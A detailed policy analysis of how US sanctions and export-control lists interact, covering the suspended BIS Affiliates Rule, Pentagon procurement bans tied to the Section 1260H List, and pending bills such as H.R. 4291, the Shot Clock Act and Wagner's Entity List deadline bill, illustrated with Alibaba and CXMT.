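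The Affiliates Rule also made listings apply worldwide. Previously, a listing for a Chinese company generally did not cover its sales office in Malaysia unless BIS had also listed the office or the goods were going on to the company in China. Under the rule, the office would face the same restrictions as the company.

Exporters would have to do much more work to comply. The government's Consolidated Screening List would no longer show every party covered by Entity List restrictions, and exporters would be liable for a mistake even if they did not know who owned the buyer. An exporter who knew that a listed party owned part of a buyer, but not how much, would have to determine the share, obtain a license or find an exception that applied. BIS argued that companies should already be checking ownership to comply with OFAC's rule, but acknowledged that the information can be hard to find, especially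 when the listed owner is a private company.

The rule did not cover companies in the United States, subsidiaries of parties on the Unverified List, or companies whose owners were restricted only because they used a listed address. For about 60 days, a general license allowed most transactions in allied countries and with certain joint ventures involving American or allied companies. A subsidiary could ask the ERC for an exclusion, but granting one would change its owner's entry, which takes a unanimous vote.

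Estimates of the rule's reach vary widely. Crowell's *BIS Issues "Affiliates Rule"*, a law firm alert, puts the number of Entity List entries at more than 3,000. Kharon, which sells screening services and so benefits from such rules, estimated that a 50 percent test would cover thousands of subsidiaries, few of them on any government list. CSIS put the number at 20,000 companies in China alone. BIS predicted 245 more license applications a year, less than 1 percent of the number it handled in 2023. That figure is a poor measure of the rule's effect on trade, because sellers who expected a refusal might stop selling instead of applying.

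### Suspension and the trade truce

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks, from September 29 to November 10, 2025. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, by Egan, Fisch and colleagues, reports that the United States announced the one-year pause on October 30, and that China agreed in return to suspend its sweeping new controls on rare earths. It also notes that BIS suspended the whole rule, including for companies with no Chinese owners. The suspension therefore also benefited foreign subsidiaries of Russian arms suppliers.

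The Federal Register (2025) notice suspended the rule through November 9, 2026, after which it would have returned automatically. On September 23, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the US-China trade truce would continue until January 10, 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS then extended the suspension to the same date, and Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) linked this extension to the truce. BIS said that it had not considered the public comments on the original rule when deciding on the extension, and left them for future rulemakings.

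By early December, BIS had announced no further change. The two governments were negotiating another extension of the truce, and Xi Jinping was expected to meet President Trump that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China had already extended a related suspension of its mineral export ban through January 27.

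But relations were still tense. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported that China threatened countermeasures against Commerce's November rule on access to advanced chips. Washington also announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China. The Affiliates Rule will come back into force if BIS takes no action by January 10. Some sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need a license during the suspension. The Standard's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* reports that BIS has said this applies to advanced AI chips.

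In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a resolution to overturn the suspension. PRIA, a legislation tracker, lists seven cosponsors, all Democrats, including Chuck Schumer. On April 30, supporters used a petition to move the resolution from committee to the Senate calendar, according to Congress Docket's *S.J.Res. 112* (2026). The suspension still ran its full year. The resolution names only the original one-year suspension, so Congress might need a new resolution to overturn the extension.

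Republicans have also supported writing the 50 percent test into law. *H.R. 4530* (2025), a bill from Representative Keith Self that predates the Affiliates Rule, would require Commerce to apply its license requirements to companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List or MEU List. The day after BIS released the Affiliates Rule, House Foreign Affairs Committee Chair Brian Mast said the committee wanted to codify it, according to Inside Trade's *Foreign Affairs chair* (2025). After the rule's suspension, Representative Michael McCaul began drafting a bill with a similar test, according to Fortnam's *Rep. McCaul plans legislation to create '50 percent' Entity List rule* (2025).

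### Pentagon purchasing and biotechnology contracts

Congress has tied a growing set of purchasing bans to the Section 1260H List. Alibaba's presence on the list is enough to rule out a new Pentagon contract with the company, so a buyer does not investigate whether its products pose a risk.

The contract ban also covers companies that a listed company controls, which is a different test from the 50 percent rules. If Alibaba owned 45 percent of a software company and controlled its board, the Pentagon could not sign a contract with the software company. If Alibaba were on the SDN List or the Entity List instead, its 45 percent stake would not by itself bring the software company under either 50 percent rule.

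From June 30, 2027, the ban will also generally cover listed companies' services and finished goods that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers. The law exempts components, so this ban will not stop a contractor from selling the Pentagon a machine that contains a listed company's part.

The BIOSECURE Act applies the Defense Department's listings to other departments' purchases. Once the act's ban takes effect, a civilian health agency will not be able to buy biotechnology from Novogene or WuXi AppTec, two listed companies that serve biotechnology researchers. The agency will not have to make its own finding about the security of patient data or the quality of the companies' work.

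The BIOSECURE Act also gives older designations new consequences. The Defense Department had listed the genomics group BGI before Congress passed the act. When the act takes effect, BGI will lose access to government biotechnology contracts without any new decision about the company. The companies that Defense removed from its list in June because they did not operate in the United States automatically escaped the contract ban too, unless another rule still covered them.

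### Automatic links compared with case-by-case review

Speed is the strongest argument for automatic links. OFAC can add thousands of names in a year, far more than BIS adds to the Entity List. The ERC would struggle to vote on every relevant OFAC listing, and under the 2024 rule it doesn't have to. The rule also doesn't require Commerce to publish a further notice, the lack of which kept CXMT off the Entity List after the committee had approved its listing.

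Carrying a listing over quickly is less useful if the two lists have different criteria. OFAC blocks people under its terrorism and weapons proliferation programs because of conduct that also gives BIS good reason to keep American goods from them. The Defense Department listed Alibaba because of affiliations with two civilian government bodies, and that finding does not show what Alibaba would do with American goods. If BIS had automatically copied the Section 1260H List onto the Entity List, it would have restricted CXMT sooner, but would also have restricted Alibaba without the specific facts its own standard requires.

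Ownership rules catch some subsidiaries that would never pass goods to their owners and miss companies that a listed party controls with a 49 percent stake. In 2025 BIS considered a lower threshold and asked for comments on one, but it adopted 50 percent, partly because exporters already knew that test from OFAC's rules. A case-by-case review can examine who controls a company and where its goods go, but a listed company can register new subsidiaries faster than the ERC can investigate them. BIS's combination of a general rule with exclusions for low-risk subsidiaries makes sense, though exclusions are hard to get because they require a unanimous vote. No company had received one when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule.

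If OFAC blocks the wrong company under one of the fourteen programs, BIS's controls automatically apply to that company as well. The mistake is relatively simple to correct, because removing the company from the SDN List ends both restrictions unless it has its own Entity List entry.

For the government, the main legal risk of copying another agency's listing is that one court decision can end several restrictions. This happened in 2021, when Xiaomi's investment ban ended along with the Pentagon designation it was based on. Separate listings with separate evidence are harder to overturn together, but they take more staff time. The Affiliates Rule puts more of the legal risk on exporters, who can face penalties for missing an owner they did not know about. BIS says that an exporter's knowledge affects the size of a penalty, so an honest mistake should bring a smaller one than deliberate evasion.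 Companies would still have to pay for research that BIS used to do when it listed subsidiaries itself.

Automatic rules are also valuable in negotiations, because a government can trade away thousands of potential restrictions by suspending a single rule. Supporters of the suspension can point out that, in return, China paused rare-earth controls that threatened American manufacturers. But the suspension also let listed companies everywhere, including those that had nothing to do with the dispute, again use separately incorporated subsidiaries to avoid restrictions. No one can say how much diversion the rule would have prevented, since it was in force for only six weeks and the general license exempted many sales.

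Case-by-case listings can also become bargaining chips, as the apparent freeze on Chinese additions to the Entity List suggests. Unlike that freeze, the Affiliates Rule's suspension had published terms and a published end date, so Congress and exporters could see what Commerce had given up and when the rule was due to return.

Writing the rules into law would make them harder to bargain away in trade talks. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would name SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei in the statute and apply a presumption of denial to chipmaking equipment and related services for them, their subsidiaries and their affiliates. Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* that subsidiaries created after the law took effect would be covered automatically. The bill was still in committee at the time of that report. Like the purchasing bans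 tied to the Section 1260H List, the bill's restrictions would not depend on Commerce keeping a regulation in force.

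## The proposed duty to notify other agencies of a new listing

The current version of the Sanctions Lists Harmonization Act, H.R. 4291, would require an agency that listed a company to notify the agencies that run the other main lists. Those agencies would then have to decide by a deadline whether to list the company too, each applying its own legal test. Automatic rules save time by skipping this second decision.

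### What the bill requires

The bill covers six lists: Treasury's SDN, NS-CMIC and Sectoral Sanctions Lists, Commerce's Entity List and Military End User (MEU) List, and the Defense Department's Section 1260H List. Within 30 days after a person or company is added to one of them, the official responsible for that list would have to notify the officials responsible for the others. Because OFAC runs the three Treasury lists and BIS the two Commerce lists, Defense would need to send only two notices about each new name, and OFAC would formally have to notify itself of each addition to the SDN List.

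An official who receives a notice has 30 days to begin reviewing whether the party "warrants inclusion" on that official's own list. The bill does not define a review, so opening a file might be enough to meet this deadline. Within 90 days of the notice, the official must decide whether to include the party, so an agency that waits 30 days to begin its review has 60 days left to finish it.

The bill would not change the criteria for any list. BIS would still need specific facts about a company's activities, and OFAC would still have to show that the company met the terms of a sanctions program. Representative Michael Waltz, who wrote the first version, told the House in 2024 that the bill "does not mandate inclusion of any entity on any list", according to the Congressional Record.

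Within a year of the law's enactment, each agency must also report to nine congressional committees. It must certify that it has met the requirements, explain how it makes its decisions, and list every case in which the process led to an addition. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The bill requires only one report, although BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, describes it as annual. Because a listing can take 120 days to go through the whole process, a report sent on the anniversary might have final results only for listings from about the first eight months.

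### How the deadlines would have applied to Alibaba

The Defense Department added Alibaba and 64 other entities to the Section 1260H List on June 8, 2026. If the law had been in force, these would have been the latest dates for each step:

| Step | Time allowed | If Defense gave notice on the last day | If Defense gave notice at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense notifies OFAC and BIS | 30 days after the listing | July 8 | June 8 |
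| OFAC and BIS begin their reviews | 30 days after notice | August 7 | July 8 |
| OFAC and BIS decide | 90 days after notice | October 6 | September 6 |

OFAC and BIS together would have had to make 325 decisions, one for each of the 65 new names on each of five other lists. Many would have been easy. The Sectoral Sanctions List applies to the Russian economy, so OFAC could have rejected all 65 names for it at once. BIS could have quickly ruled out the American subsidiaries, which it generally cannot put on the Entity List.

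For Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, OFAC would have had to decide whether each company operated in China's defense or surveillance technology sector, and BIS would have had to decide whether the facts showed a significant risk to US security or foreign policy interests. The deadline for these decisions would have come soon after a White House meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping, which Mondaq's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reported was scheduled for September 24. Commerce, which had reportedly been avoiding new Chinese listings for diplomatic reasons, would have had to list the companies at a sensitive time or formally decline to.

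The bill's timetable also fits badly with the Entity List's procedure. If BIS had begun its review on August 7 by sending a proposal on Alibaba to the End-User Review Committee, the committee would have had until September 6 to vote. If the losing side had then appealed at every level and each level had taken its full time, the dispute would have reached the President around October 13, a week after the bill's deadline. The President has no deadline for deciding. It is unclear whether the committee's first vote would satisfy the bill, which places the duty on a single "Federal official" even though the committee makes the decision.

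### The bill's progress in Congress

Waltz, a Florida Republican, introduced the original bill, H.R. 5613, in September 2023. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 that December, according to ProPublica's *H.R.5613*. On September 9, 2024, the House passed it by voice vote under a fast procedure for bills with wide support, which limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority.

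Three days later, Senators Marco Rubio and Jeff Merkley introduced S. 5043, which had the same duties, deadlines and six lists. It went to the Senate Banking Committee. The House bill skipped that stage because on September 18 Senator Maggie Hassan objected to further action on it, a formality that under Senate rules put it straight onto the calendar of bills ready for debate, as the Congressional Record's *Measure Placed on the Calendar* (2024) shows. The Senate did not vote on it, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

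Representatives Randy Fine, a Republican, and Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, reintroduced the House text almost word for word as H.R. 4291 in July 2025. BillTrack50 lists ten sponsors, of whom Moskowitz is the only Democrat. The House referred the bill to its Foreign Affairs and Armed Services committees. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on December 3, 2025, and the Congressional Budget Office published a cost estimate on December 19. In September 2026 PolicySoup, another tracker, still showed the bill at the committee stage.

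Fine also tried to attach the bill to the yearly defense authorization act, which Congress nearly always passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 15, would add H.R. 4291's notice, review and reporting requirements to the fiscal year 2027 defense bill as a new section. To reach the House floor, the amendment needed the approval of the House Rules Committee.

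The committee left out the sanctions text. The rule that the House adopted on July 21 allowed 320 amendments, and the full list in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* does not include it. Fine's only amendment on that list requires military colleges to disclose foreign gifts of more than $50,000. The House passed the defense bill on July 22, 216 to 212. The Senate had failed on July 14 to get the 60 votes needed to begin debating its own version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

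Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on a final defense bill by mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to "get resolved at the same time" as defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Negotiators could still add the notification duty to the final text, but the House did not provide a version of it.

If Congress does not pass H.R. 4291 before the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The change of party need not hurt the bill, which has had bipartisan support since 2023. Its main difficulty so far has been getting floor time, especially in the Senate.

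### Arguments for the bill, and its cost

Supporters present the bill as a way to make agencies work together without telling them what to conclude. Waltz said it would create a "bureaucratic incentive" to coordinate and help agencies "maximize the penalties to these bad actors when it makes sense". Rubio said it would stop China, Russia and Iran from exploiting a "disjointed policy", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Aim to Increase Coordination on Export Controls, Sanctions*. Representative Andy Barr, who managed the House debate for the Republicans, called it a "good placeholder" until Congress passed limits on American investment abroad.

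These arguments rest on the assumption that agencies fail to act partly because they do not know what other agencies have done. Waltz's only example was a company that could still use banks after Commerce had denied it an export license. The bill would help in that case only if the company was also on a list, because a license denial would not trigger a notice. Waltz also complained that European allies often do not sanction the same companies as the United States, which the bill does not address.

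Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, supported the bill but opposed "a one-size-fits-all approach" to penalties. The two positions are compatible, since OFAC could learn that a company was on the Entity List and reasonably see no need to freeze its assets.

Still, the bill requires an agency that receives a notice to consider adding a restriction, but does not prompt anyone to ask whether an existing restriction is too harsh. An official who expects questions from Congress may also find it safer to add a name than to explain why a company that another department considers dangerous is missing. The pressure to add names would be strongest for the SDN List, where a wrong listing does the most damage. No one can yet know how strong this pressure would be, but the legal tests would limit it.

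In its cost estimate for the bill, *H.R. 5613, Sanctions Lists Harmonization Act* (2024), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the required reports would cost less than $500,000 from 2024 to 2028. It thought existing staff could handle the notices and extra reviews, because a few agencies run all six lists. New listings could also reduce visa fees, lower spending on federal benefits for people denied entry, and raise income from fines. The office considered these effects insignificant because it expected any additional restrictions to affect only a small number of people.

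If that forecast is right, agencies would carry out many reviews but add few names. The low cost is more plausible for the reports than for the reviews. The office's estimate covers the effect on the federal budget but not the work that BIS's staff would have to put aside to meet the deadlines.

### What a duty to decide adds

Notice alone would change little, because the agencies already publish nearly all their additions to these lists. A BIS official could read about Alibaba's listing in the Federal Register a month before Defense's deadline for sending a notice. The requirement to decide matters more, because agencies can currently leave a question open for years.

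Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies best illustrates what the bill would change. Treasury has reportedly added no companies since 2021, and no other department can require it to consider one. Under the bill, Treasury would have 120 days to decide whether to add each company that joined the Entity List or the Section 1260H List. It could refuse them all, but only one by one, and members of Congress could ask for its reasons.

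Other departments would also gain some influence over the Pentagon's list, because a new Entity List entry would require the Pentagon to decide whether to list the company. The bill would change the Entity List process less, since any ERC member can already propose a name and get a vote. But it would require a decision even if no member wanted to put time or political capital into a proposal.

The case of the memory-chip maker CXMT shows the limits of this duty. Defense listed CXMT in January 2025, so the bill would have required BIS to decide on it by May. The ERC approved the company for the Entity List in 2025, but Commerce did not publish the decision. The bill requires an agency to make a "determination" but not to publish or carry it out, so Commerce could have met every deadline and still kept CXMT off the list.

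The reporting clause would not necessarily reveal such a case. Agencies would have to tell Congress which names they added because of the process, but not how many they refused or why, so a committee would have to ask why BIS had declined to list Alibaba.

### Names without evidence

The bill requires the listing agency to notify the others only of "the inclusion" of a party. The agency need not send its evidence, its reasons or the name of an official to contact. Existing law already obliges officials to share some evidence of export violations, but that duty does not cover much of the material behind a sanctions or Pentagon listing.

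An agency that received only a name would have 90 days to build its own case, which for OFAC means a full evidentiary memorandum. The Pentagon's published grounds for listing Alibaba would give it little to start from. An official with little evidence and a fixed deadline will probably refuse, even if the listing agency has evidence that would have changed the decision. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the listing agency to send its unclassified grounds with the notice and to let cleared staff see the rest.

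Notifying other agencies might be more useful when a listing is classified, since the law requires Defense to publish only the unclassified part of the 1260H List. H.R. 4291 covers the list that Defense has "maintained and published", which may leave out classified names. The 2024 Senate bill covered the list that the Secretary maintained, without the word "published", so it might have included them.

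### Reviews that could not lead to a listing

Most of the work would come from OFAC's listings. OFAC made more than 3,000 new listings in 2024, nearly all outside the two smaller Treasury lists. If the bill had applied that year, the three agencies would have had to make about 15,000 decisions, five for each name. The ERC would have had to consider more than six times as many parties as the 465 it added to the Entity List in 2023.

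Many of these decisions would be absurd. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that in one week in the fall of 2026, OFAC designated 56 people and businesses that it linked to the Sinaloa Cartel and the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The Defense Department would have had to decide whether each of them was a Chinese military company. The 21 individuals in the Sinaloa group could not have qualified, because the department's list is for companies.

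On November 19 OFAC sanctioned three funeral homes in Ontario, saying that a member of the 'Ndrangheta, an Italian mafia group, controls them. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that OFAC gave the homes' customers and suppliers until December 18 to wind down their dealings. Under the bill, OFAC could have waited until December 19 to notify BIS and Defense, which could have taken until March 19, 2027 to decide. BIS would have had little to add, because its 2024 rule already requires a license to send American goods to parties blocked under the order OFAC used.

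An official could dismiss a whole week's cartel names in a single memo, so the volume need not overwhelm anyone. But officials who reject thousands of names in bulk may also give too little attention to the few that deserve a proper review. The bill could avoid most of this problem by requiring a decision only when the party could be eligible for the second list. For example, Treasury would not have to consider adding a Mexican money exchange to a list of Chinese military-industrial companies.

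### Parties the bill leaves out

The bill does not cover BIS's Unverified List or Denied Persons List, the State Department's arms-trade and nonproliferation lists, the forced-labor list or the Federal Communications Commission's Covered List. Leaving out the Unverified List is defensible, since a failed inspection is weaker grounds for a sanction than the grounds for most listings. The omission of the Denied Persons List is harder to explain, because the parties on it have lost their export privileges for breaking the rules.

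The bill appears to apply only to future listings. Its first deadline falls 30 days after a party joins a list, and that date has passed for parties already listed. Most of the mismatches that Rhodium Group's researchers counted in 2024 would therefore remain, and Alibaba would not get a review if Congress passed the bill now. But the text could be read differently. Defense publishes its list every year, so a company that stays on it is arguably "included" again each time, and all 188 entities could then need new reviews every year. A similar question arises when OFAC sanctions a party again, as it did in November with the 'Ndrangheta, which had been on the SDN List since 2008.

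The bill would also not require agencies to report removals. OFAC removed 11 Ethiopia-related names in September 2026 because the national emergency behind the sanctions had expired, according to Mondaq. If BIS had earlier added one of those parties to the Entity List after a notice from OFAC, OFAC would not have to tell BIS that the sanction had ended, and BIS would not have to review its own entry. A company listed by mistake could get off the first agency's list and still face the second agency's restrictions. The annual Entity List review might catch this, but a duty to report removals would be easy to add to the bill.

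### Repeated reviews and missed deadlines

One listing could set off several rounds of reviews. Suppose BIS had responded to Defense's notice by adding Alibaba to the Entity List on October 6, 2026, and OFAC had decided the same day not to list the company. BIS's addition would itself be a new listing, so BIS would have until November 5 to notify the other agencies. OFAC would have until February 3, 2027 to decide on Alibaba again, and Defense would have to review a company that was already on its list.

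The second round could be worthwhile if BIS had found new facts about Alibaba's use of American technology. But since BIS would not have to send those facts, OFAC might review Alibaba again with the same evidence. The process would eventually end because a company can be added to only six lists. The bill could spare agencies the extra work by exempting parties they had reviewed in the past year, unless they received new information.

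The bill sets no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline. It also does not count a missing response as approval or refusal, or send overdue decisions to a higher official, as the appeals system for export licenses does. There is some reason to worry about delays, since BIS staff often missed the bureau's own deadlines for entries on its internal watch list.

Agencies would have a reason to keep better records during the first year, since officials would have to certify to Congress that they had met every deadline. After that certification, the agencies would not have to tell Congress whether they were still meeting the deadlines.

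## Required reports, deadlines and votes on listings

A narrower duty to compare lists is already law. Section 8531 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, requires the President to report periodically on whether Chinese parties on five other US lists qualify for the NS-CMIC List, Treasury's list of companies whose securities Americans may not trade. It does not require the President to report whether companies on the NS-CMIC List also belong on the Entity List or the Section 1260H List.

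The President has to apply Treasury's existing test, so a company does not qualify just because it is on another list. The Pentagon's published grounds for listing Alibaba, for example, would not settle whether the company qualifies. Officials preparing the report would need to know what Alibaba sells and to whom, so they would have a practical reason to ask other departments for their files. The notification required by H.R. 4291, by contrast, includes only a name.

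A report that a company does not qualify for Treasury's list would also be useful. When members of Congress asked Treasury why the train maker CRRC was on the Pentagon's list but not on Treasury's, no law required the government to explain. If the President reported that CRRC does not qualify, Congress would know that the lists differ because of the legal test. Treasury could still leave CRRC off its list after a report that it does qualify, because Section 8531 does not require a listing.

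### The CCP Sanctions Shot Clock Act

Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill on May 20, 2026 that would close this gap. Under the U.S. Senate's *Chinese Communist Party Sanctions Shot Clock Act* (2026), or S. 4581, Treasury would have one year from each report to add every qualifying company identified in the report that was not already on the list. It would then have to publish the revised list in the Federal Register. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee.

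If the President submitted a report on January 15, 2027 finding that Alibaba qualified, Treasury would have to list the company by January 15, 2028. If Treasury waited until that day, the ban on buying the shares would begin on March 15, 2028, and American investors could keep selling them until January 14, 2029, more than two and a half years after the Defense Department named Alibaba. H.R. 4291 would have required Treasury to make a decision within 120 days of the Defense Department's listing, though Treasury could have decided against listing the company.

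The bill has no waiver and no exception for a company that changes during the year. If Alibaba sold the business that had made it eligible, Treasury would still have to list it and then consider a petition for removal. The bill does not stop Treasury from granting the petition.

In practice, whoever drafts the President's report would make the decision instead of the Treasury Secretary. This could make the report less candid, because an official who would freely write "qualifies" when the word has no consequence may hesitate if it leads to an investment ban a year later, perhaps during trade talks. The President could also delay the ban by reporting late, since the year runs from the day of submission.

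Treasury would also need evidence that could survive a lawsuit. In 2021, a federal court blocked an investment ban on Xiaomi after finding that the Defense Department's evidence for the underlying listing was probably inadequate. If a report gave only a list of names, Treasury would have to gather the evidence itself under a deadline, and it could not conclude that the evidence was insufficient.

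### The Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act

Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, wants to speed up Entity List decisions. Under her bill, H.R. 8169, the 30-day deadline for the End-User Review Committee (ERC) would run from when a department submits a proposal rather than when Commerce circulates it. Inside Trade links the bill to a longstanding concern among some House Republicans that BIS is too lenient.

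The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a 44 to 0 vote for the bill on April 22. A substitute text from the chairman, Brian Mast, replaced Wagner's. Her original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (2026), sets out the procedure in detail, but the substitute may differ on some of the points that follow.

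Under the bill, any ERC member could send a proposal to add, remove or change an entry directly to the committee and request a vote. Members can currently make proposals through the chair. A 2024 version of the bill kept that step, and State, Defense and Energy would have submitted their proposals to Commerce, according to The Lobby News' *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act*.

Treasury's role under the bill is less clear. The bill defines the committee by reference to the current regulation, under which, according to BIS, Treasury takes part only "where appropriate". Treasury might therefore still need another department to propose a company like Megaspeed, which Treasury wanted listed.

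The committee must vote on a proposal within 30 days of its submission. The chair can add 15 days if the department that made the proposal agrees that the committee needs more information, including on the proposal's likely effects. Any longer postponement needs the agreement of every member, so Commerce could not delay a vote alone. If Defense had proposed listing Alibaba on June 8, 2026, the day it published its own list, the committee would have had to vote by July 8, or by July 23 with the extension.

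Each member has one vote, and a majority can add a name to the list. The chair cannot decide alone or override the result. These rules largely repeat the current ones, but putting them into law would stop Commerce from changing them by regulation.

The legal test would change more. The current standard requires specific facts and, for future conduct, a "significant risk". Wagner's text requires only that a majority determine that the party has engaged, is engaging or "is at risk of engaging" in such activities. Almost any large Chinese technology company might be "at risk" in some sense. BIS could perhaps keep its stricter wording in the regulations, but a department that wanted a listing could cite the looser statute.

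License applications involving a newly listed company would face a presumption of denial for any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A majority of the members who voted for the listing could choose a milder policy. For example, if State, Defense and Energy outvoted Commerce, any two of them could soften the terms, and Commerce would have no say. A department that opposed a listing but expected to lose would therefore have a reason to vote for it, because only members who voted for the listing could influence the terms.

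The bill sets no default outcome if a vote isn't held by the deadline, so the proposal would be neither approved nor rejected, and nobody would face a penalty. However, the bill preserves the existing appeals system, so a department could still try to take a dispute to higher officials and eventually to the President.

Wagner's text also specifies a majority only for additions, so removing a name would apparently still require a unanimous vote. Companies would then be added faster, but any one department could keep a company on the list unless another department appealed. The text contains cross-reference errors. One clause cites a paragraph on extra information as the source of the rules on adding a company, and another cites the licensing policy where it evidently means the rule on postponing a vote.

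### The delay after the vote

The bill addresses delays before the committee votes, but the best-documented delay comes after the vote. A 30-day voting deadline would not have helped with the memory-chip maker CXMT, because the committee had already approved its listing.

Under Wagner's text, the chair must tell Commerce's Assistant Secretary for Export Administration about every final decision "so that" the official "may implement" it, but the text sets no date for publication. Commerce could lose a vote on CXMT in July, send the required notice the same day and still have published nothing by December. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that requires publication within a set number of days.

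The deadline could still help with names that never reach a vote, perhaps including the unlisted companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. The bill would have let another department force a decision on those companies if Commerce had been holding back proposals to list them, but it would have changed nothing if no department had proposed them.

### The bill's prospects

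On September 9, 2024, the day the House passed the first harmonization bill, Wagner moved to pass an earlier version of the current bill, H.R. 7151, under the same fast procedure (Congressional Record, *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act*, 2024). The House passed it, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, where it stopped.

The current bill has a Senate companion, but the 2024 bill's record does not show one. Senators Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) introduced the companion, S. 4840, on June 18, 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List* (2026), it has the same 30-day vote, which the committee could suspend only by unanimous agreement, and Blackburn's staff say it would give every member an equal voice. Blackburn said it would make the list a "fast, decisive, and enforceable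 tool".

As of early June, Congress Docket's *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* listed no action on the House bill since the committee vote. In July, the House Rules Committee allowed Wagner's floor amendment to the fiscal year 2027 defense bill on definitions for open-source intelligence, but not her Entity List proposal. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

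Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, when Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other measures on chips and chipmaking tools. None of the three sets deadlines for listing votes. If the final text omits Wagner's and Scott's bills, each must pass separately before this Congress ends or be reintroduced in the next one.

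The MATCH Act, one of the three measures, goes further than setting a deadline. Its April version would name five Chinese companies, including CXMT, in the statute itself, so no committee would have to vote on them. Negotiators softened some of its terms but made few changes overall, according to Eastland. If the names are in the final law, Congress will have restricted certain sales to CXMT while Commerce's own decision on the company remains unpublished.

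### Votes on whole rules

H.R. 8036, a bill from Representative Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, would let other departments propose export rules as well as names to list. The committee approved it on the same day as Wagner's bill, but by only 25 to 19. In June, Baird offered similar provisions as an amendment to the defense bill, but the House Rules Committee did not select it for debate.

The amendment, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of State, Defense or Energy send a proposed rule directly to the Export Administration Review Board, the cabinet-level body that now hears appeals. The board would have 30 days to vote. A member who needed more information could add 30 days if the proposing department agreed. If a simple majority accepted the proposal, Commerce would have to begin writing the rule. This power would expire after three years.

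For example, the amendment would allow State, Defense and Energy to propose ending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, outvote Commerce three to one, and require Commerce to start the process. Commerce might not have to finish it, because the amendment sets no deadline for a final rule. Even so, a president who wanted to use the suspension in trade talks would need the support of at least two of the four departments.

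The amendment would also order the State Department to review China's military-civil fusion policy within 30 days. The review would cover whether export policy can treat any organization in China as purely civilian and whether adding companies to the Military End User (MEU) List would reduce the risk. Within 90 days, the Secretary of State would have to consider proposing changes, including additions to that list, and the board would vote on any proposals. If State concluded that no Chinese company is purely civilian, a chip seller could find it much harder to show that Alibaba is not a military end user.

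The close vote suggests that lawmakers agree more easily on speeding up decisions about particular companies than on letting three departments write Commerce's rules. That is sensible, because a mistaken rule can affect a whole industry rather than one company and its suppliers.

### The US-China Commission's larger proposals

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up to advise it, has recommended broader changes. In 2021 it proposed that when the government sanctions a Chinese company under one authority, the other authorities should apply automatically unless the government grants a waiver. In 2025 it proposed combining export controls and sanctions in one agency. Agencies need not follow these recommendations unless Congress legislates.

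The commission's 2021 proposal would restrict Alibaba by default, and officials who thought the penalty too harsh would have to seek a waiver. Under H.R. 4291, the company would remain unrestricted unless an agency acted. The freeze on Chinese additions to the Entity List would have mattered much less under the commission's proposal, because another department's listing would have taken effect on the Entity List without action by Commerce.

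But if the rule covered every major list, one listing could do far more damage. The Pentagon's finding about Alibaba could block the company's bank accounts, stop American exports to it and force American funds to sell its shares. Congress would have to rewrite the legal test for each list or accept that companies could be listed without meeting it. The government could use waivers to avoid the worst results, but it might need hundreds of them because the existing lists overlap so little.

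A single agency would let investigators use one file for both an export restriction and a financial sanction, without having to guess what a separate department knew. BIS could no longer delay action on a name that OFAC wanted listed, since both would answer to the same head. The Defense Department's list would stay separate unless Congress moved it too.

If one agency ran both export controls and sanctions, its head could also halt both at once, and a president who wanted calm before a summit would need to persuade only that official to hold back. Separate agencies have more trouble acting together, but keeping them separate also makes it harder to suspend every restriction in a single negotiation. A merger would also take staff time from bureaus that already have trouble keeping their records in order.

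### What each measure would force an agency to do

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What the government must do | Who can still keep a company off | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 8531 | Law | The President reports which Chinese parties on five lists qualify for the NS-CMIC List | Treasury | Company stays off |
| CCP Sanctions Shot Clock Act | Introduced in the Senate | Treasury lists every company that the report finds to qualify, within a year | The President, by finding that it does not qualify | Company stays off, in breach of the law |
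| Notification duty (H.R. 4291) | Approved by a House committee | Agencies notify each other, review the name and decide | Each agency, for its own list | Company stays off |
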